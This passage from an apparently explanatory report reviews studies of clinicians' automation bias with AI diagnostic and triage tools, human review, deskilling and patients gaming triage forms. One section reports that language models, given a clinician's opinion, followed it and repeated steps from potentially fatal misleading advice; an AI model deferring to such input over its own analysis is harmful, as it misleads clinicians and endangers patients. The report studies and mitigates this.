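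Wrong advice made doctors much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from AI. Radiologists were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38%. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at resisting it, so a survey of their trust in AI would have misrepresented what they did.

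This result supports the misinformation explanation, but the estimates are imprecise. Among the internal and emergency medicine doctors, the effect of the advice's accuracy, measured in odds, could have been up to three times as large under one label as under the other. The experiment also had no group without advice. The result suggests that doctors don't treat a machine very differently from a colleague when they read X-rays, but can't rule out a moderate difference.

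A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gives a small hint in the other direction. It used only correct advice and again varied whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI. Across 222 physicians and six cases, diagnoses were more accurate with the AI label, by about 3% for radiologists and 4% for the other doctors, though the difference was not significant in either group separately. If doctors are slightly readier to accept correct advice from a machine, they may also be readier to accept wrong advice, but this experiment did not test that.

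Doctors don't always defer to machines. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did very well on its own. If the doctors had copied its answers, they would have scored about as well as it did.

Whether a nurse would have believed the same advice from a colleague makes little difference to the patient, but it matters more for training. If clinicians are especially likely to accept wrong advice from a machine, teaching them how AI fails might help. If they are inclined to accept any plausible suggestion, they need practice in forming their own view.

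Even if individual doctors treat advice from software and colleagues alike, software can spread a mistake much further. A triage tool that underestimates back pain gives the same wrong rating at every practice that uses it, while a colleague with the same weakness misleads only the few people who ask her opinion. Gaube and colleagues also point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software may show its answer before they have looked.

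The misinformation argument is harder to apply to errors of omission. The GP who skimmed past the man with the numbness had not been told anything false about him. She may have inferred from the missing red mark that his message was safe, or she may have focused her attention elsewhere. The fair comparison is with a receptionist who had gone through the inbox and marked six requests by hand.

### Anchoring and the pathology experiment

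Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. A nurse who sees "level 4" before she meets the patient might settle on level 3 when she would otherwise have chosen level 2. The software's rating has influenced hers even though she didn't accept it. A rating from a colleague, or even an irrelevant number, could have had the same effect.

Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure automation bias and anchoring in the same experiment. They asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This is hard to do by eye, and it matters because genetic tests can give false results if a sample contains too little tumour. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. The system was very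 accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. A case was one in which an expert first placed an image on the correct side of the threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, which is within the range given in the 2012 review. In another 29 assessments, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one.

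The AI nevertheless brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. In triage, however, a small change in a score can change a patient's urgency level, so a tool that improves the average estimate can still push more cases across an important threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one.

The researchers measured anchoring by how far the experts moved towards the AI. If an expert first estimated 20%, the AI predicted 40% and her final answer was 30%, she moved half of the way, a weight of 0.5:

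weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In a statistical model of all the assessments, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could partly tell good predictions from bad ones, but the bad ones still influenced them.

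A weight near 0.5 can be reasonable, because someone with two equally good and independent estimates should average them. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is often too little. The weight of 0.30 for poor predictions is more worrying, though the experts could not be certain which predictions were poor.

A more serious weakness of the design is that nobody repeated the task without AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day might easily say 27% two weeks later, and if the AI had predicted 30%, this would look like automation bias. The weights have the same problem, because a fresh estimate and a good prediction both tend to be near the truth, so they would be similar even if the expert had never seen the prediction. Some of the 38 harmful changes and some of the apparent anchoring are probably ordinary inconsistency,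 and a third round without AI would have shown how much.

The experiment also can't fully separate automation bias from anchoring, which the researchers treat as part of automation bias. Both measures record movement towards the AI's number. To isolate anchoring, the researchers would have to show some experts the same number from a source they had no reason to trust.

### Time pressure and experience

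The pathologists did not follow the AI across the threshold more often under time pressure, making 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure makes automation bias more severe, but chance could explain the difference, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. There is better evidence that pressure increased reliance in general. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer).

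The timing of advice may matter as much as time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with people who weren't experts in the task. In one, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time were worse at moving away from it when it was wrong. In the other, participants made their own decision before seeing the advice, and those with less time were less likely to change their decision. Hurried people seem to stay with whatever came first. A busy nurse who sees the software's rating before she sees the patient may therefore follow it too readily, while one who forms her own view first may ignore the software even when it is right.

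More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, so the difference between those with under 5 years and those with over 15 was about 0.18. Only two participants had under 5 years' experience, so the estimate for that group is uncertain. Pathologists who were more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. A clinician's confidence in a decision made with the tool is therefore a poor sign that they have checked its advice.

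*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made a bigger difference. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
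|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, and the difference between them appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A department that assessed its junior staff only on cases where the tool was right might not notice how much they depended on it. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong.

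Other research has produced similar findings. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, though experts and more self-confident participants were less likely to follow it. Participants agreed with incorrect advice less often than with correct advice, so they were not accepting it blindly.

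### Advice that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both useful and harmful changes of mind. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with links to its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported each answer, and could then change their own.

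The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. The study's other figures imply that the model's answer was right in six of those 23 cases, so wrong advice can't have caused those changes. They may have been slips or second thoughts, so a change from right to wrong isn't always automation bias.

That leaves 17 correct answers that physicians gave up when the model was wrong. These make up about 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the model wrong. The pathologists' 7% is also a share of all decisions, so it would be higher as a share of the cases in which the AI could have misled them. Rates based on all decisions are more useful for estimating how many patients a tool will harm, and the higher rates for judging how well clinicians resist bad advice.

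Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought the sources backed the wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. However, the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so physicians who were already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously.

Chanda and colleagues reserve the term "automation bias" for people who accept nearly all advice. They don't apply it to the overall pattern, because the physicians resisted wrong advice about as often as they adopted correct advice. But on the broader definition, a physician who drops a correct answer because of an irrelevant citation has given the output more weight than it deserves.

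### How much of this concerns triage

Almost all of this evidence concerns diagnosis or reading images. Participants in the experiments by Qazi, Jabbour, Gaube, Dratsch, Rosbach, Chanda and their colleagues did not have to decide how soon a patient should be seen. Published experiments that deliberately include errors in the advice given to triage nurses, call handlers or receptionists are hard to find. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates how accurate AI advice needs to be for nurses, but it relies on data from people who weren't nurses.

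The closest experiment concerns life-saving treatment in emergency departments. In a study by Mastrianni and colleagues, 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with an AI summary of the important information, or with the summary and a recommendation. They made more correct decisions with the recommendations than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer.

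This is encouraging, partly because these participants make urgent decisions for a living. The recommendation also appeared at the end of each case, when many had already made up their minds, so they could use it as a check. Triage software often shows its rating earlier. The researchers found no significant difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation, so the advice may have added little.

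Findings about how wrong advice affects diagnosis don't apply directly to triage. A doctor who mistakes a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia may still send the patient to hospital straight away. A triage nurse can make a dangerous mistake without naming a disease, by choosing level 4 instead of level 2. Nurses can also see and question the patient, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had only a page of text. Call handlers and receptionists have less clinical knowledge to help them recognise bad advice, and may do worse than any of the doctors in these experiments.

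The effect of following wrong advice also depends on whether the tool overestimates or underestimates urgency. Hong and colleagues conclude from their review of 40 studies that generative AI tends to over-triage. Nurses who follow it too readily would mostly send people to be seen sooner than necessary, which lengthens the wait for everyone else. These errors are less dramatic than a missed heart attack and harder to trace to the tool.

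*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that tested for undue influence in real care. Some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation and others did not. The researchers then tested whether a computer could tell the two sets of clinical notes apart, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's text, but weaker evidence that they would have resisted bad advice. The researchers planted no errors, and a doctor who agrees with a correct assessment may write the same note she would have written without it.

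Most experiments also last an hour or two, while triage staff may use the same tool for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 149 were medical. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

Wang and Baiocchi divide the full effect of a tool into an immediate effect, which is the change when someone first uses it, and a habituation effect, which is the further change after long use. Suppose a new tool at first raises the share of patients a nurse rates correctly by 5 percentage points. Over the next six months she gets used to it and checks less, which lowers the share by 8 points. She is now 3 points worse than if she had never had the tool, but a one-afternoon trial would have recorded only the improvement.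 Wang and Baiocchi also propose measuring what happens when someone loses the tool after long use, which would show whether that person's own skills had declined.

With long use, staff could also get better at recognising the tool's mistakes, but only if they find out what happened to their patients, and call handlers and triage nurses often don't.

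## Whether human review makes automated triage safe

Defenders of automated triage often argue that its mistakes matter little because a member of staff checks each result before anyone acts on it. Official guidance relies on the same idea. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that humans should make the final decision, and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as diagnostic AI.

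Human review can make automated triage safe only if the reviewer has information the tool didn't have and enough time to use it. She must also be able to tell wrong advice from right, keep that skill after years of working with the tool, and be free to overrule it. A reviewer who lacks any of these can still approve every result, so the records may show a safeguard that isn't working.

### How good a reviewer has to be

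Suppose a tool gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of these errors, but also spoils a share *w* of the correct results by changing them to wrong ones. The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

A reviewer who seems careful may barely reduce the error rate, because review can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a tool makes mistakes in 100 of 1,000 requests, and the reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but spoils 5% of the 900 correct results. She removes 50 errors and adds 45, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

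Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a tool that errs in 10% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one. With a tool that errs in 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The same reviewer therefore helps a poor tool and harms a very good one:

| Tool's error rate | Errors the reviewer leaves | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error rate |
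|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.95% | 5.45% |

A reviewer who knew that a triage tool was right 99% of the time would probably change fewer of its results. She would wrongly change fewer correct ones, but she might also read less carefully and miss more errors.

The formula counts every mistake equally. If the 50 corrected mistakes were emergencies that the tool had rated as routine, and the 45 new ones were colds that got a same-day appointment, the review would be well worth having. If it were the other way round, the review would be dangerous, although the final error rate would still be 9.5%. A service therefore needs to know whether its staff raise or lower the ratings they change.

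### When the reviewer reads the same form

A doctor reviewing an online request often has little information about today's symptoms beyond what the patient entered into the tool. If the patient has hidden a symptom to avoid A&E, or left it out because she didn't know it mattered, the doctor reads the same misleading account.

Suppose the tool makes 100 mistakes, 60 from false or missing answers and 40 from misjudging accurate ones. A doctor who reads only the form corrects 30 of the 40 and none of the 60. If she also changes 45 correct results to wrong ones, the total rises to 115. If she then phones some of the patients and corrects half of the 60 mistakes caused by false or missing answers, the total falls to 85.

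Even this may be optimistic, because the doctor will ring patients whose forms puzzle or worry her, and a form that a patient has altered to look routine gives her no reason to ring. She could find some of these cases by ringing a few randomly chosen patients with routine ratings, but it would also mean ringing many people who are fine.

A doctor reviewing a triage form can fill some of its gaps from the medical record, if they open it and know what to look for. An emergency nurse is in a much better position because she has the patient in front of her. "A human reviews every result" can describe either situation, although the nurse checks the result independently and the doctor may only be rereading the form.

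### Time, judgement and freedom to overrule

Trials of doctors working with AI tend to allow more time than a busy practice can. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), doctors spent an average of ten to twelve minutes on each written case. A GP who spent eleven minutes on each of 100 online requests would need more than 18 hours. Even at the four minutes per request that Salisbury and colleagues assumed, the GP would need nearly seven hours. GPs already report decision fatigue from long runs of online requests.

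A practice could save time by reviewing only the results with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose staff check 250 of 1,000 results, and these include 70 of the 100 errors. The reviewer from the first example would correct 35 errors and wrongly change 9 of the 180 correct results, leaving 74 mistakes. Checking everything would take her four times as long and leave 95. But this approach works only if most of the tool's errors have low confidence scores, and nobody would check the 30 errors among the other 750 results.

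A reviewer who recognises wrong advice also has to find the right answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, some without AI and others with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. In the most successful format, GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly. The radiologists followed its correct diagnoses at least 91% of the time and rejected about 70% of its wrong ones.

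GPT-4 alone, which made errors in 20% of cases, was more accurate than any group of radiologists. By the formula, this means that the radiologists corrected at most 37% of its errors. If they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the right one, they would have made errors in at most 13% of cases. In many of the cases they didn't correct, they must therefore have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A triage nurse can do the same by changing a triage level from 4 to 3 when the patient needed a 2.

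The reviewer may also hesitate to overrule the tool. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that agreeing with AI could seem less risky than having to defend overruling it. This is speculation about motives, but a nurse who accepts a wrong rating can point to the software, while one who overrules a correct rating is solely responsible for the mistake.

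Raising a patient's urgency is usually easier to defend than lowering it, so nervous reviewers may correct some under-triage but leave most over-triage alone. The NHS 111 call handlers whom Turnbull and colleagues observed could not lower a call's urgency themselves.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Gitau argues that pathologists who hand routine slides to AI will examine fewer cells themselves, and may gradually lose the skill to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known attempt to measure such a loss was in colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

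Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

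If lost skill caused the whole fall, these doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found. But the centres also became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

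The colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although chance could explain that difference. If the doctors had become worse only at working without AI, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the software explains less of the decline. A worse possibility is that the doctors looked less carefully even when the software was on.

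Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which followed one hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. In 4,712 matched patients examined over three years, detection without AI did not change much, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but points out that the doctors weren't beginners and that the research team included developers of the software.

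Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop they found "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a reply to letters about the study, they and a colleague were more cautious, which better fits their evidence. They described the finding as hypothesis-generating and called for better studies to establish whether the effect was real.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention rather than simply getting worse, with less effort going into spotting growths and more into exposing every part of the bowel. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it.

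The doctors in both studies got some of this practice because they often worked without AI. A receptionist or GP whose tool rates every request would get none, so any loss of skill could be greater. A triage service could hide the ratings on a small sample of requests and compare the staff's decisions with what the patients turned out to need. It would have to do this from when the tool is introduced, because later tests alone couldn't show whether staff had got worse.

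Trainees may be at more risk than experienced staff, because they could come to depend on the tool before learning to work without it. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Those early in their careers relied on it more and often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using it. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the doctors best able to catch the tool's mistakes are the least likely to be using it.

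### Doctors and AI together

There is good evidence that doctors can do better with AI. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), a study of more than 330,000 colonoscopies, 42 randomly selected US veterans' facilities received AI for the procedure. Their adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while the rate at 97 comparison facilities fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. That is a gain of nearly 5 percentage points relative to the comparison facilities.

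*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose even though half of the doctors who answered a survey at the facilities using AI said it gave too many false alarms. The study did not establish whether the doctors' own skills had declined, and it compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it, not with AI alone. Colonoscopy also suits this kind of cooperation, because the doctor sees the bowel directly and can check each mark on the screen against it.

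Everett and colleagues gave written cases to 70 US doctors, randomly assigned to see advice from a specially instructed version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% using only conventional resources, then 82% after seeing it. The AI also made very low scores rarer, which may matter more for safety than the average score.

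The AI alone scored 87%. Doctors working with it did no better, though the differences from the AI's score could be due to chance. Some of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again, which nobody tested separately.

In a study described in *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, junior doctors became more accurate when they could consult a strong model's list of possible diagnoses, and the models improved when they received the combined lists of several doctors. The numbers of doctors and cases were modest, but this is some evidence that doctors and models together can do better than either alone. Few triage services, however, would have enough staff for several doctors to consider each case, as they did in the study.

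In trials that use written cases, the doctor and the AI read the same text, which removes much of what a human reviewer can add. These trials probably underestimate the value of a nurse who can examine the patient. They may better estimate the value of a GP who reads the same online form as the tool, and their results are not very encouraging for that kind of review.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

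One remedy for anchoring is to have staff record their own rating before they see the tool's, although they may then ignore the tool when it is right. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who saw the AI's output first and those who saw it after making their own assessment. But those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right in this trial, and the researchers planted no errors, so the design favoured doctors who were readily influenced. The result could easily have been the opposite with a less accurate tool.

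Among doctors who gave an answer before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%. Recording their answers before and after makes it possible to count these changes.

A doctor who answers first can also influence the AI if it receives her answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's opinion, and told the models to make their own analysis. The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when an expert's opinion included it, and 5.4 points less often when the opinion left it out.

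Part of the improvement was probably copying, since the expert had supplied the answer. The harm ranged from almost none for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o. A doctor who tells a chatbot what she thinks may therefore learn very little from its agreement.

The models also repeated an average of 32.1% of the steps in misleading opinions that other clinicians had judged potentially fatal. The researchers cut this to 5.3% by running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Telling the models that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to misleading opinions. A simpler solution for triage is to have the software produce its rating before it receives the nurse's, and to show her that rating only after she has entered her own.

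### Withholding doubtful advice

A tool could instead show its advice only when the advice is likely to be right, and otherwise leave the decision to staff. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this with 259 US hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read nine cases of severe breathing failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together.

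The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. One group saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message in place of each doubtful one, saying that the model was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the predictions the system identified as doubtful, nearly all of which were wrong.

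| Outcome | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians left a condition untreated about as often when the AI withheld its prediction as when it showed them a wrong one. The researchers suggest that some took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm before continuing that it did not mean this.

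This would be a serious problem in triage, where leaving an urgent patient untreated is usually the worse mistake. If most requests carry a coloured label, a busy GP could easily read a missing label as "nothing to worry about". A label that says "not assessed: read in full" might work better, but it would need testing. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, missed treatment rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the others. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The study was also too small to compare the groups reliably.

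The experiment also tested the method under favourable conditions, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were doubtful, and would show some wrong ones that it had rated as reliable. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors, but it can't explain the difference between the two randomly assigned groups.

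### Reminders and traffic lights

Qazi and colleagues found that errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

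The control group saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

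This is a worthwhile improvement from something that takes seconds to read, but the range includes effects too small to matter much. The physicians received the reminder and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light does more than prompt physicians to think harder, because it gives them three more assessments of the advice. It may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones, because three models can probably detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. The light would then be green beside wrong advice.

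The 7.6 points are also an average over sound and flawed advice. A warning light could make physicians reject more wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice that the light mistakenly flags. Suppose a triage tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and a light raises the share of these errors that staff fix from 50% to 70%. If the light also raises the share of correct results that staff wrongly change from 5% to 8%, the final error rate rises from 9.5% to 10.2%.

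### Explanations

An explanation might help a reviewer notice that the tool has misread a case, or it might make wrong advice more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues found that the format of the explanation mattered a good deal. Some radiologists saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, some saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and some saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

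| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five diagnoses (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

The list did badly, although doctors often use such lists to keep an open mind. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

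The researchers credit the success of step-by-step reasoning to physicians being better able to check it, but the figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Its advantage over the bare diagnosis came instead from radiologists accepting somewhat more of the correct diagnoses, and from GPT-4 being right more often when asked to reason in steps (80% of cases against 75%). In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. The 30% figure also rests on just four cases.

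Explanations seem riskier for people with less medical knowledge. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study in which family doctors and members of the public judged pictures of skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its diagnosis alone reduced the public's accuracy by 14.6%, and a written explanation increased the loss to 21.1%. When the AI was right, people gained most with the explanation. The explanation made them follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, rather than helping them tell which it was.

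The doctors were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, though, their confidence better reflected whether they were right. A practice might therefore show the tool's reasoning to its GPs and give receptionists something plainer, such as the patient's own words with any warning signs highlighted and an instruction to ask the duty doctor about those signs.

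## How far the responses can be predicted and measured

A service would benefit from knowing how patients and staff will react before it changes its questions or warning labels. But in the protocol for an evaluation of AI triage by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, a research institute, Shaw and colleagues write that AI systems work best with certainty, whereas human behaviour is "inherently unpredictable" and may affect what the tools produce.

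This is a fair description of individual patients, but too sweeping for groups. In the chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, one of the three works the protocol cites in support, all four groups tended to underestimate urgency, and a designer can plan for that. The trial's stronger support for the claim is that simulated patients were a poor guide to which cases real people would find hard. Researchers may therefore have to watch real people to find the patterns in their behaviour.

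### One patient, a direction and an amount

A forecast can concern what one patient will do, which way patients as a group will shift, or how far they will shift.

In Yorkshire and the Humber, 68.6% of callers whom NHS 111 told to go to A&E went there. The best prediction for any one of these callers is that they will go, but it is wrong almost a third of the time. The same figure gives a good forecast for a group of 1,000. If callers decide independently and nothing else changes, between about 657 and 715 will go in 19 out of 20 such groups.

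Something else usually does change. The corresponding figure in London was 43%, partly because the researchers there counted only the first service each caller contacted. A manager who used the Yorkshire figure to forecast the London one would have overestimated it by 60%.

The direction of a change in behaviour is easier to predict when people have one obvious motive. For example, patients send online requests early when a practice caps the number it accepts. Changes in pain scores are harder to predict because patients' motives conflict. If some exaggerate their pain and others play it down, the average score could rise or fall.

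The size of a response is the hardest thing to predict. Salisbury and colleagues considered anything from a 10% fall to a 30% rise in demand plausible for online forms, and one practice underestimated its own workload. A trial in a similar service is probably the best guide, but it may mislead if appointments there are easier to get.

### When a false answer is worth its cost

Strategic classification is the study of how people change the information a decision rule uses to get a better result, and how to design the rule to account for this. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might choose pupils by the number of books in their homes. Parents who found out could fill an attic with cheap, unread books.

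In their model, the designer publishes a rule, and a person who knows the rule can alter her details at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection −1, so she gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. She makes the change only if it costs less than 2. For a triage form, the general version is:

value of the preferred outcome − value of the outcome an honest answer would bring > cost of changing the answer

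Discomfort at lying, or fear that the doctor will notice, might deter a patient from giving a false answer on a form; money rarely does. Hardt and colleagues also use "gaming" for tactics that are not dishonest, such as buying the books, but the inequality applies in the same way to false answers.

Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 at each pain score from 1 to 10, fill in a form that offers a same-day call to anyone who enters 7 or more. The call benefits each patient by 5 units, and each point of exaggeration subtracts 2. By entering 7, a patient with a true score of 6 gains 3 units and one with a true score of 5 gains 1, so both exaggerate. A patient with a true score of 4 would lose 1 unit, so she answers honestly. The form now receives 300 sevens and no fives or sixes, and the practice has to make 600 calls instead of 400.

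In this example, nobody falsely enters an 8, because people who exaggerate do so only as much as they need to. The model therefore makes the fairly precise prediction that false answers will collect just past the threshold.

A designer who foresaw this could raise the threshold to 9. Patients with true scores of 7 and 8 would then exaggerate to reach it, those with a 6 would not find it worthwhile, and the practice would make exactly the 400 calls it intended. But this works only if everyone exaggerates when it is worthwhile. If half the patients always tell the truth, a threshold of 9 denies a call to 100 honest patients with true scores of 7 or 8.

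People may also differ in how easily they can give a false answer. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, a 2018 paper, extends the model to two groups that differ in this way. On a triage form, a patient with a nurse in the family might know which words sound serious, while one who struggles with written English might find it hard to change any answer. Raising the threshold to allow for the first patient's exaggeration would harm the second.

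Hardt and colleagues doubt that a rule would stay secret for long, since details leak and outsiders can work it out from its results. An online form with a back button makes working it out very easy. A patient who enters 9 and gets a warning, then goes back, enters 8 and gets none, has found the threshold in two attempts.

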